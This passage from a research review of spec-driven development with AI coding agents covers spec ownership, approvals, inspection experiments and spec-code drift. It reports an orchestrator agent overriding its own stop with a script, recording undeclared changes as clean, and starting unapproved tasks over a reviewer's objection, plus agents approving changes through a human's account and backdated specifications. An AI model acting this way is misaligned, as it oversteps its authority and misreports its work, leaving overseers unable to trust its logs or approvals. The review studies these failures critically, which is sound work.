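The agents' specifications were more complete than those of unknown origin, with acceptance criteria in 91% of them compared with 73% of the others. So a full set of criteria is poor evidence that a person decided what the software should do.

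In a survey of 33 of the students, a third agreed that the specification was truly theirs. They reported reading a median of 30% of the generated code before committing it, and 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague. Pinto and colleagues did not ask how much of the specifications the students had read.

Students who had read more of the code felt more ownership of the specification and the application (a correlation of 0.36). The share of specifications written by agents wasn't clearly related to how much ownership they felt. Reading may therefore make up for some of what people lose by not writing, but this is an exploratory result from a small class, and students can feel ownership of a system without understanding it.

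One team built its application without any specifications. On the day of the deadline, a student asked the agent to create some that appeared to date from the start of the project, telling it that "it cannot be from today". The team then replaced the repository's history with one containing 22 commits that added specifications, three of them dated before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues found the original history in GitHub's activity record. A repository's history can show that specifications were added after the code, as the earlier predictions proposed, but only if nobody has rewritten that history.

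The assignment gave students unusually strong reasons to cut corners. It counted for 30% of their grade and required 100,000 lines of code, and 39% of those surveyed had never written a specification for an AI tool before. Professional developers also have to maintain their software for longer than a week. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how often people hand over the specification at work than of how easily they can do so.

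### Approvals submitted through a person's account

Companies often rely on recorded approvals to show that a second person has checked a change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines these records at Bashi AI, a three-engineer London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many coding agents at once, mostly through a personal GitHub account.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main codebase, excluding automatic bot updates. All had passed the required test and been approved by an account other than the author's. In 71 cases, or 27%, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Agents had also marked that they helped write 57 of those 71. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

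Manji stresses that these are not 71 missing human decisions. In some cases Manji had made the decision and an agent passed it on, in others the agent decided, and nobody recorded which.

The other approvals don't prove close reading either. One of the two other engineers had agents read the diff (the display of what has changed), run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings before approving. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Both engineers said review helped most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values.

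These approvals were all for code at one small company, but a tool that asks someone to approve a specification has the same problem. If an agent can use the clinic manager's account, an approval from that account doesn't show that the manager saw the 30-minute limit. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, accepting required approvals only from people, and stating what an approval means. For the session rule, the clinic could define approval to mean that a nurse has compared the limit with how the ward uses its computers.

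### Bainbridge's irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working properly. The operator has less practice at the task than before and knows less about what the process is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone called to an automated plant in an emergency has no time to do this.

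Operators also struggle to watch for problems that seldom happen. In experiments, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little changed. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

A required approval can fail in the same way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people often pay little attention when an agent asks for permission to act. A reviewer who has approved 50 sound specifications has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and can approve it without taking in the number.

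Agarwal and colleagues use Bainbridge's argument to explain the position of people who must resolve discrepancies between specifications and code that agents wrote. The argument also applies to the first draft, since people who review an agent's draft haven't had to make the choices in it themselves.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, while a reviewer can take an hour over a specification or ask a nurse about it. Bainbridge thought that if engineers had automated a decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, a person couldn't monitor it, since they had no sound basis for rejecting the computer's choice. That could apply to a manager reviewing an agent's technical plan, but not to a nurse reviewing the session limit, because the nurse knows more than the agent about how the clinic works.

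One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. A software team could similarly have its members write some specifications themselves, including a few that an agent could easily draft.

### Reading only the acceptance criteria

Skimming a specification is sometimes reasonable. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that some parts matter more than others, and the researchers agree that the method is partly designed for selective reading. The problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria express what people want. Much of the rest is there for the agent. A nurse, for example, could skip the database fields and read only the scenario in which a session expires.

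The interviews give this defence some support. Eleven interviewees set or checked acceptance criteria themselves, or had people define or review the tests. Only two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. But people who find checking easy may still miss errors, and Agarwal's team acknowledges it can't show that these practices prevented any defects.

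The defence also depends on people who skim choosing the right parts. Of the 12 interviewees who read specifications partially or left them to agents, only four reported a human check on the criteria or tests (11 interviewees did overall). The other eight may have read the criteria without mentioning it. Six of those eight called verification hard or unsolved.

Even a careful reader of the criteria can miss a decision that the agent recorded elsewhere. If the technical section counts automatic page refreshes as activity, a nurse who reads only the criterion "when 30 minutes pass without activity" won't know that. Reading only the criteria is safest when they include every decision that affects users.

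Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. They want tools to show the required behaviour first and any change to the criteria separately, so that a reviewer would see the limit change from 30 minutes to five without searching the document. They also propose comparing criteria that people wrote, criteria that people reviewed and criteria that nobody checked, by counting the defects that the resulting tests miss.

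## Whether a specification helps reviewers find errors

People who read a specification closely can still miss errors, both in the specification itself and in the code they compare with it. The experiments on comparing code with a specification are recent and small, while the best-known ones on finding errors in a specification date from the 1990s.

### Five reviewers and two banking services

In an article for InfoQ, Garg tested whether specifications improve a model's code and whether they help people review it. For the second test, AI models wrote two versions of a banking service that could transfer money, pay interest and enforce daily withdrawal limits. Five reviewers, with three to ten years' experience, each reviewed both versions, one with the specification and one without, and Garg varied which version came with it. The reviewers worked alone and couldn't run the code or use an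 AI assistant.

The specification included business requirements, two levels of design and a list of 20 named rules. For example, `transfer_idempotent` requires a transfer to happen only once, even if the customer's phone sends the request twice. Reviewers without the specification saw only the code and a description of the operations it offered. By Garg's count, one version of the code broke the rules in 11 places and the other in 10.

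| Average per review | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Number of departures found | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Findings tied to a named requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification made almost no difference to how many departures the reviewers found. In total, they found 28 with it and 27 without it, and missed about half either way. Reviews with the specification took longer because people went through the rules one by one. They took almost nine minutes per departure found, compared with about five without it.

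Reviewers also felt more confident when they had the specification, although they missed just as many faults. The difference in confidence could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but it suggests a risk that someone who has worked through 20 rules will feel they have checked the code thoroughly when half of its faults are still there.

Garg then repeated the experiment with three AI models as reviewers. Over 90 reviews, the models found 37.6% of the departures with the specification and 37.7% without it. They tied 67% of their findings to a named requirement when they had the specification and none when they didn't. Because the 90 reviews came from three models reading the same two programs, they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent reviews would be.

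### What the zero means and what five people can show

Garg counted a finding as tied to a requirement only if the reviewer named the rule the code broke. Reviewers without the specification had no rules to name, so they could only score zero, however good their findings were. Garg acknowledges that the zero is "structural".

The 81% is more informative, because it shows that even with a list of named rules, reviewers didn't connect about a fifth of their findings to any rule. Garg's article doesn't report how often reviewers named the right rule, or how many false alarms they raised with and without the specification. A specification could plausibly reduce false alarms, since it lets a reviewer check whether odd behaviour is intentional.

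With only five reviewers, a statistical test can show little more than whether everyone changed in the same direction. If the specification had no effect on review time, the probability that all five would still change in the same direction is:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

Garg reports p = 0.043 for both time and tied findings. A common approximation for larger samples gives this value when all five people change in the same direction. An exact two-sided signed-rank test gives 0.0625 in that case, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Garg describes the results as a pilot signal rather than proof.

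It's plausible that checking 20 rules takes longer, even without a significance test. The small sample is a bigger problem for the conclusion that detection didn't improve, because an experiment with five people could easily miss a moderate benefit. If one reviewer had spotted one more departure, the average would have moved by about two percentage points, well over the 0.7-point difference that Garg found. Five reviewers also can't be divided equally between the two versions, so any difference in difficulty wouldn't cancel out completely.

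Similar totals also don't mean that the reviewers found the same faults. The specification might have helped them notice some faults while distracting them from others.

### Rules that a reviewer can guess

Garg's choice of a banking service may help explain why the specification didn't improve detection. Reviewers without the specification still found about half the departures from its rules, probably because many of the rules were common sense for a bank, such as not creating money or making the same payment twice.

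A developer can't infer the clinic's five-minute limit from common sense, so code that ends a session after 30 minutes gives no reason to suspect a mistake. With a specification that includes the limit, the developer can see the mismatch. A specification may therefore help reviewers most with rules that are particular to one organization, and Garg's experiment may not have included enough of these rules to show this benefit.

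Experiments with AI reviewers provide some support for this. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on small Python functions, each with one planted bug, and compared their reviews with executable specifications, which a computer can run as tests. The AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the subject was. One function used the wrong method of interpolation (estimating a value between known ones). In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct. Each set of experiments used only five functions, so the results show that AI review can fail but are a poor estimate of how often it does.

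Drawing on a practitioner's experience, O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* similarly argues that AI tools can check code properly only if they have the right kind of written requirements, which most projects lack.

Garg's study also gives a reason to keep people reading code. Reviewers found some real defects that a test suite missed, so Garg had to inspect the source to establish the list of departures. A team that replaced its code reviewers with those tests would have released the service with those defects.

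### What a traceable finding is worth

A specification can make errors easier to act on even if it doesn't help reviewers find more of them. Reviewers without the specification often said they "could not tell whether the behavior was intended". If a reviewer reports only that something about transfers looks wrong, the developer may reply that it's meant to work that way. But if the reviewer reports that a repeated request moves the money twice, which breaks `transfer_idempotent`, the team has to decide whether to correct the code or change the requirement.

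Garg wants teams to record that decision by keeping the approved specification with the approver's name, the version and model used to generate the code, a list of the code's departures from the specification, and a note of how a person resolved each one. An auditor could then trace a piece of the program to an approved requirement and a named person. In a bank or a clinic, such a record could justify an extra 21 minutes per review.

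But the record would contain only the departures that somebody found. In Garg's experiment, nearly half of them would have been missing, and an auditor couldn't have known that from the list, even if every entry had an owner and a resolution. The record could also miss errors in the specification itself, because a reviewer could trace the code to the clinic's mistaken 30-minute limit and find nothing to report. As Manji found at Bashi AI, an approval under a person's name may also have come from an agent.

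A team might also get much of the benefit in less time if reviewers read the code first, then looked up only the relevant requirement for each problem they found. Garg didn't test this. Reviewers would no longer check every rule systematically, so this approach would make sense only if that check really does find no additional errors.

Garg presents traceability as urgent because regulatory duties "are landing now", in the second quarter of 2026, and cites the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. An amendment has since postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules cover AI systems with particular uses, and an ordinary banking program probably wouldn't become one just because an AI system wrote its code. The other two frameworks Garg cites, an international standard for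 managing AI and the US government's AI risk framework, are voluntary. Banks and hospitals may have other reasons to keep traceability records, but the AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet require them to.

### How many faults people find in a specification

In the 1990s, researchers tested how well people find faults in a specification before anyone writes the code. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading a specification, with 48 graduate students as reviewers. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, in a follow-up with the same main title.

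Teams of three inspected two specifications. One described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known faults), and the other described a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). Some of the faults were in the original documents, and the researchers introduced the others by accident when they adapted them. Each person read alone for up to two hours, then met the rest of the team to compile a list of faults.

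Some teams received only a description of the kinds of fault to look for. Others used a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each of the three readers followed a different procedure for finding one kind of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing or ambiguous functions. Porter and Votta call these procedures "scenarios", but they are instructions for a reader, unlike the scenarios in an OpenSpec file.

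| How the team read | Water level, students | Water level, professionals | Cruise control, students | Cruise control, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set method | 43% | 24% | 31% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 17% | 24% | 15% |
| A different procedure for each reader | 57% | 43% | 45% | 33% |

Professional teams found 38% of the known faults when each reader had a separate procedure and 21% when they didn't. For students, the rates were 51% and 35%. The checklist, then standard in industry, did no better than having no set method, and it did worse for the professionals.

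These rates are low for the effort involved. Three professionals with no set method spent up to six hours between them reading the water-level specification and found about ten of its 42 known faults. The true rates may be even lower, since the documents could contain faults that the researchers also missed.

The numbers don't transfer directly to a Spec Kit file. Most of each document was in a formal notation laid out in tables, and the professionals prepared with two 75-minute lectures and one practice inspection. The students were taking a course in formal methods, which may be why they did better. Short prose should be easier to read, and there is less of it to search for faults. But skilled readers who were looking for faults still missed most of them, so a manager who skims a specification before approving it will probably miss some too.

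The advantage of separate procedures is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure for professionals averages only two inspections. Teams that used the procedures in the first round had to keep using them in the second, so Porter and Votta couldn't rule out that those teams were better to begin with. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the experiment and got partly different results.

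The meetings didn't help, because professional teams found an extra 5.0% of the faults while talking but left out 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that people may forget a fault or let colleagues talk them out of it. A team that discusses a specification should therefore have each reader write down problems beforehand and keep that list.

If separate procedures do help, a team could use them to review an agent's draft. At the clinic, a nurse could compare every time limit with how the ward works, and a developer could look for terms with more than one meaning, such as "inactivity". Another colleague could look only for missing cases, such as what happens to unsaved notes. Each reviewer would have a reason to stop at a particular sentence, which a general request to "review the spec" doesn't provide.

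These experiments provide the least evidence about the nurse's part of the review. Porter and Votta compiled their list of faults by studying the documents, which let them find missing information, contradictions and incorrect functions. They might not have recognized a clear, consistent rule that was wrong for the people running the steam generator. The clinic's 30-minute limit is an error of this kind, so even a perfect score in the experiment wouldn't show that a reviewer could catch it.

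### When ChatGPT helps with the reading

People who find a specification tedious to check can ask an AI system for help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 undergraduates at the University of Florence. Each student inspected requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT and one without. One document had 40 requirements with 21 known flaws, and the other had 39 requirements with 19.

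The students looked for nine kinds of flaw, including vague pronouns, subjective words such as "user-friendly" and contradictory numbers. They also judged whether each flaw was harmful. For example, one requirement for the game Snake says the snake grows by one block whenever it eats, but the document gives a conflicting number elsewhere. This is harmful because a programmer can't satisfy both requirements.

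The students identified flaws less accurately with ChatGPT. It had no significant effect on how well they judged whether a flaw was harmful, and it didn't save them a significant amount of time. Students generally improved in their second inspection, but those who had used ChatGPT in the first improved less. Broccia and colleagues think that people may learn to inspect requirements more slowly when they learn with AI help.

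The students were beginners using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models. A current model might find many more of the flaws, and an experienced analyst might be better at rejecting its bad suggestions. The result still matters for teams that plan to make up for inexperienced reviewers by giving them an AI assistant. Broccia and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly assessed the model's output by itself, and a model that does well alone doesn't necessarily make its user more accurate.

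None of these inspection experiments used a specification drafted by an agent. Agents' drafts may contain fewer contradictions and vague pronouns than the documents tested, so a larger share of their mistakes would sound reasonable. The clinic's 30-minute rule, for example, would pass most of the checks that Broccia's students made.

### Whether projects with better specifications have fewer bugs

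In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and task lists in 114 open-source repositories. They gave each repository zero to three points on each of ten qualities, including whether its requirements were unambiguous, complete and possible to verify. For example, one repository required queries to return results within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices, which is much easier to check than a requirement that queries be fast.

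They then examined 109 of the repositories for signs of software quality:

| Median for each group | Lowest-scoring third | Middle third | Highest-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Likely bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Likely security flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |

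Claudino and colleagues found that projects with the best specifications devoted a smaller share of their commits to fixing bugs. Clear requirements and tests may have prevented mistakes or exposed them early. But those projects also had about four times as many contributors, and a larger team may have more people both to write careful specifications and to test the software and review its code. Claudino and colleagues didn't adjust for team size or other differences between projects, and they warn that the results can't establish cause.

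The bug-fix share is also an indirect measure of quality. The researchers counted commits whose messages began with terms such as "fix:" or "hotfix", so the result depends partly on how a team labels its work. The share also falls when a team adds more features, even if the number of fixes stays the same. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 90 bug-fix commits for a typical project in the lowest third and 111 for one in the highest. This crude calculation suggests that the better-specified projects may have fixed just as many bugs while making more commits of other kinds.

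The results on the other measures are not much clearer. An automated scanner found about the same density of likely bugs in the highest and lowest thirds. Security flaws were about half as common in the highest third as in the lowest, but most common in the middle third. The researchers also tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted. Testing for differences in either direction would roughly double the p-value for bug-fix commits, from 0.034 to above 0.05.

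Claudino and colleagues measured the quality of the documents but not whether anyone reviewed them. A clear specification could improve a project by giving the agent better instructions, even if no person read it again. The scanner checks code for suspicious patterns, so it wouldn't flag a session limit that was wrong for the clinic.

The researchers turned their findings into 40 recommended practices, and a majority of the 15 practitioners they interviewed agreed with every one. Teams could use the practices to review an agent's draft, but Porter and Votta's results are a reason not to give each reviewer all 40 as a checklist. Dividing them among several reviewers might work better. One practitioner predicted that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created".

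Hill's *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026) examines a much larger sample of 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Hill identified specification-driven work from signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. But an issue can be a one-sentence complaint from a user. A pull request that linked to "I keep getting logged out" would show one of those signs even if the team had never written a specification for sessions. Comparing defects in pull requests with and without these signs can therefore test whether documenting the reason for a change helps, but it can't isolate the effect of writing a specification before the code or of having a person review it.

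## Whether specifications and code stay in agreement

A specification is useful for oversight only while the program follows it, even if reviewers have read it closely. The two can stop matching while the agent is writing the code (implementation drift) or later (specification decay). Some supporters believe automation solves both problems. According to InfoQ's *When Architecture Becomes Executable* (2026), spec-driven development "eliminates drift through continuous enforcement", meaning that automatic checks keep testing the code against the specification.

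### A mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong

The first row below is the clinic's example of implementation drift. The second is its example of decay, in which a developer shortened the limit in the code after a security complaint.

| What the clinic wants | Specification | Code | Result of the comparison | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 | 60 | Mismatch | The code |
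| 15 minutes | 30 | 15 | Mismatch | The specification |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 15 | Mismatch | Both |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 30 | Agreement | Both |

The comparison can't use the first column, because what the clinic wants may not be in either file.

A tool that repairs mismatches automatically therefore has to treat one side as correct. Spec Kit's `converge` command brings the code into line with the documents, so it could undo the security fix and restore the 30-minute limit. The Codex team's agent corrects documents to match the code, so it could turn an accidental 60 minutes into the official limit. In both cases the code and documents would match again, so the next check would pass.

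The project's history can help show whether the specification or the code is right, but somebody still has to ask the clinic. If the code changed after the specification and the commit message mentions a security complaint, the code is probably right. If an agent changed the number during unrelated work and gave no reason, the change may have been an accident.

Chad Fowler argues in *The Spec Can Come Later* (2026) that when the specification and the code disagree, the specification is often at fault. Fowler, who tells teams to "delete the code, keep the spec", says his own first attempts at specifying a system are always wrong, and that "some requirements don't exist until an implementation breaks them." He would build a first version to find out what he wants, then write the specification and have an agent rebuild the program from it, as Paltenghi and Chandra did. A team that treats every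 mismatch as a fault in the code could throw away what it learned by building. But rebuilding the program only tests whether the specification describes the first version, so a wrong session limit in that version would carry over to the second.

### Why one commit doesn't mean decay

Practitioners quoted in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* had trouble with both kinds of divergence. One Reddit post complained of "spec rot" in every framework, and another advised developers to "stop trusting what the agent says" and use code to check its claims. An interviewee moved the system description into a document in each folder because specifications "are often likely to get out of date".

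Most of the practitioners who described comparing specifications with code made the comparison when they finished a change. A check at that point can catch implementation drift, but not decay that starts three months later. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that implementation detail makes specifications more prone to decay. If the clinic's specification names the function that ends a session, renaming the function makes the document wrong even though nurses would see no difference.

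In the public repositories, 81.5% of the specification files have only one recorded commit. This is weak evidence of neglect, because many of those files are OpenSpec's archived records of finished changes, which nobody needs to edit again. The sample contains 19,067 such archived files and 6,644 of OpenSpec's main specifications.

Archiving also restarts a file's recorded history, and a specification whose rules haven't changed doesn't need a second commit. The figure is therefore a poor measure of whether specifications go out of date.

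Teams also disagree about whether to keep specifications up to date. Most of the tool makers Agarwal's team interviewed maintained "living" specifications, which they revised as the system changed. Some tool users did the same, some added a new file for each change and left the old ones unchanged, and a few discarded the specification once the code was finished. Discarding a specification prevents it from becoming outdated but leaves reviewers without it when the code next changes.

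The researchers also collected 5,979 pull requests associated with changes to specifications, and 81.2% of them changed code as well. This suggests that when developers edit a specification, they usually edit the code with it. To measure decay, one would also need to know how often they change code without updating the specification.

### Code changes without documentation

The closest evidence comes from *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026). They analysed 29,669 pull requests that five coding agents made in 2,585 repositories between December 2024 and August 2025. They counted "documentation drift" whenever a pull request changed at least one code file but no documentation file, which is closer to specification decay than to implementation drift. All Markdown and text files counted as documentation, so a typical specification would too.

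By this measure, 63.2% of the requests changed code but not documentation. The share ranged from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for the coding agent Devin. Among requests that developers or automated systems merged, the share was 55.2% for new features, 76.8% for bug fixes and 77.5% for reorganizations of existing code.

Many of those changes needed no new documentation, because reorganizing code shouldn't alter what it does, and a bug fix often makes a program match a document that was already correct. But the clinic's 15-minute limit could also be added as a bug fix, and agents seldom changed the documentation when they fixed bugs.

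The measure also counts an unrelated changelog entry as a documentation update but ignores an explanation on an external website. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable data for human developers, so they can't say whether agents are worse. Their data end a month before GitHub launched Spec Kit. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents did by default than of what they do when a workflow requires them to maintain a specification.

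Files that changed without a documentation update usually did not get one soon afterwards. Within 90 days, 24.0% of them changed again in a request that also updated documentation, compared with 48.2% of files whose first change included a documentation update. Some of this difference arises because certain projects document everything. But in the 487 repositories with both kinds of change, updating documentation with a file still raised the chance of a later documentation update by about 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 35).

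Files that changed without documentation were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix within 90 days (16.6% versus 14.9%). This doesn't show that missing documentation caused the bugs, because the comparison didn't account for the type of work. Bug fixes rarely came with documentation, and they may be concentrated in files that already had problems. When whole pull requests are compared, the documented ones were more likely to be followed by a bug fix, because they were nearly four times as large and so included more files that could later need one.

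Merging was also fast enough to raise doubts about oversight. Half of the merged requests with documentation were merged within 40 seconds, and half of those without it within about three minutes. Automated systems handled much of the merging. People had little time to compare the code with any document, unless somebody had checked the work before the agent opened the request.

An outdated document can also mislead the next agent. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed an outdated instruction file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. Agents may give instruction files more weight than other documents because these files tell them how to work, but specification-first tools tell agents to follow the specification too. At the clinic, an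 agent that read "30 minutes" in the old document could therefore reverse the security fix while working on something else.

### A new rule with the old tests

The documents can also change while the code stays the same. *Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement* (Markus Eisele, 2026) gives an example from work with Bob, IBM's coding assistant. The design for a shopping-cart policy changed from 30 days to 90. The code still used 30, but every requirement identifier remained connected and all the old tests passed.

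Suppose the policy sets how long a shop keeps an abandoned cart. The relevant lines might look like this:

```
Design:  CART-1  Keep an abandoned cart for 90 days (previously 30).
Code:    CART-1  Delete the cart after 30 days.
Test:    CART-1  On day 31, the cart is gone.
```

A program that checks the links finds `CART-1` in all three places. The test confirms that the cart is gone on day 31 and passes. Both checks work as intended, but the test still compares the code with the old rule. In Eisele's words, the new decision "hadn't reached the assertions", the statements in a test that set the expected result.

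Somebody has to rewrite the test to expose the mismatch. The new test checks that the cart is still there on day 31 and gone on day 91, and the old code fails it. Piskala's method of keeping specifications and code in agreement depends on this rewrite.

Better links wouldn't have helped in Eisele's example, because none were missing. To prevent lost links, Schlathölter (2026) proposes in *ReqToCode* to build them into the code itself, warning that links between requirements, code and tests "degrade silently" as each of the three changes separately. For a case like Eisele's, a tool could instead record the exact wording of the requirement behind each test. If the wording changed, the tool would block the work until somebody confirmed that the test was still right.

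*Shortening a limit can be even harder to detect than extending one.* Once a developer updates the shop's code to 90 days, the old test fails because the cart is still there on day 31, which prompts somebody to correct the test. Suppose the clinic cuts its session limit from 30 minutes to five. Its existing test moves the clock forward 31 minutes and checks that the session has ended. That test passes with both the old code and the new code, so it can't show whether anyone changed the limit. The clinic needs a test that checks whether the session has ended at six minutes.

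Eisele also describes a Java program that reserves items from a shop's inventory. A model checker, which explores the possible sequences of steps in a formal specification of a system, found a sequence that let two callers both reserve the last item. A separate proof in Lean confirmed an arithmetic rule. Neither showed that the Java program matched its formal specification, so Eisele still needed tests and a review to check that. A formal specification can therefore also diverge from the code, unless a tool generates the code from it or proves that the two match.

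### A workflow that could ignore its own stops

Teams can also try to prevent divergence by restricting what an agent may do. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, a user approves the specification, plan and task list in turn. A separate agent carries out each task and may change only the files listed for that task. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory, and it must stop if it finds a change that wasn't declared in any completed task.

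Nearly all of these controls are instructions to the model they restrict. Abdo and Brom, who designed the workflow, examined the records of nine features in seven of their own projects from September and October 2026. Five of the features were books, research dossiers or papers, not software. The orchestrator recorded 247 checks, flagged undeclared changes in 11 of them and stopped work in four.

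| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Times the check stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, with the users' request or authorization | 3 | 0 |
| A command that tested the work | 1 | 0 |
| The agent carrying out a task | 1 | 1 |

The agents that carried out the tasks therefore mostly kept to their declared files. The orchestrator was less reliable. In one case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the result to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued.

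That case began when the orchestrator asked whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to a list the users had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited them and started work within two minutes, without asking. When the users saw the new figures, they ordered it to put the old ones back. An agent could similarly change a specification after users approve it, so an approval needs to refer to a fixed version of the document.

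The 11 flagged checks understate how often files changed outside the tasks. Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. At least three times, the orchestrator also took a new inventory that treated such changes as part of the starting point. The saved inventories cover whole rounds of work instead of individual blocks, so nobody can recalculate all 247 results.

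Even a perfect version of this check wouldn't show that code matches its specification, because it only detects which files changed. If the specification said 30 minutes and an agent wrote 60 in a file it was allowed to edit, the change would pass.

### Repeating the comparison until it finds nothing

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a more direct attempt to make code match its specification. The program, itself a coding agent with 717,725 lines of code, needed a display panel to stay open throughout each AI request. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it later without interrupting the work or losing any text. No existing tests covered this behaviour.

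An agent wrote a specification, and fresh sessions of the same agent then compared it with the existing code 14 times. They made about 85 corrections, 25 of them estimated because some records were lost. The number of files in the plan grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. After the agent wrote the code, 17 more rounds of checking the code against the frozen specification led to 116 corrections. The process ended after two rounds in a row turned up nothing.

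A person ran the program only at that point, after 201 corrections in all. It worked the first time, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in about 30 later sessions. The project's older tests also showed no damage to existing features. The whole change took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

When the specification and the code disagreed, the agent was to correct the specification before the freeze and the code after it. That rule can work for a three-day change with a clear goal, but the clinic may learn something new at any time. Even in Abenhaïm's project, the finished change touched 189 files, 29 more than the specification had listed. Abenhaïm also revised an interface decision after release, so a specification that stayed frozen would be out of date on that point.

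The agent itself identified the 201 corrections, and nobody independently confirmed that they fixed real defects. The number of corrections from the code comparisons didn't fall steadily, with two in the fifth round, 13 in the eighth, 10 in the fifteenth and none in the last two. A round with few findings was therefore weak evidence that little remained to fix. Two rounds with none are stronger evidence, but sessions of the same model may miss the same defects.

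Abdo and Brom's records give another reason for caution. Their reviewing agent sometimes checked a document again after a review had reported no "blocking" problems, which are problems serious enough to need fixing before delivery. In six of 30 such repeat reviews, it reported one. The document had changed in between, so some of those problems may have been new.

Nobody reviewed Abenhaïm's code, and Abenhaïm only skimmed the first version of the specification, which eventually grew to 55 pages. The project's success is therefore evidence that an agent can make code match a long document, but not that a person can verify the document. Abenhaïm could check the main requirement by closing and reopening a panel, whereas a wrong session limit at the clinic would be much harder to notice. This is also a single case without a comparison, and Abenhaïm's company makes the agent.

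### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

Abdo and Brom recommend moving their checks into software that the model can't bypass or rewrite. The software would compare the contents of files, save an inventory after every block and impose the stop itself. They haven't tested this version.

Instructions do have some effect. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, attempted 76 paired tasks. It never went beyond the request when the prompt listed what it could and couldn't do, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that list. But instructions can fail on something as simple as counting. In a study by Dhruv and colleagues, one process ran for 67 rounds even though its prompt set a limit of 30, which a few lines of ordinary code could have enforced.

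Software can enforce a rule like that because the rule is exact. The clinic could likewise block any change to its session code unless the specification changes too. That would stop a developer who shortened the limit in the code but forgot to update the specification. But the developer, or an agent, could satisfy the rule by editing an unrelated sentence, much as an unrelated changelog entry counted as documentation in De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's study.

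Other enforced rules have similar gaps. Eisele's cart policy would have passed a rule that every requirement must have a passing test. At Bashi AI, agents used Manji's account to meet the requirement for a second person's approval. Software can check that an approval exists or that a file has changed, but a person still has to judge whether the approved rule is right.

Strict stops also interrupt people when nothing important is wrong. Cloud-sync software caused six of the 11 flagged changes in Abdo and Brom's projects, and a stop that the orchestrator couldn't ignore would have halted the work each time. After one such interruption, the users told the orchestrator to continue without asking at every step. Abdo and Brom suggest listing known outside programs in advance so that the check can separate their changes from the agent's. They also suggest giving users a formal way to add a task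 while work is under way.
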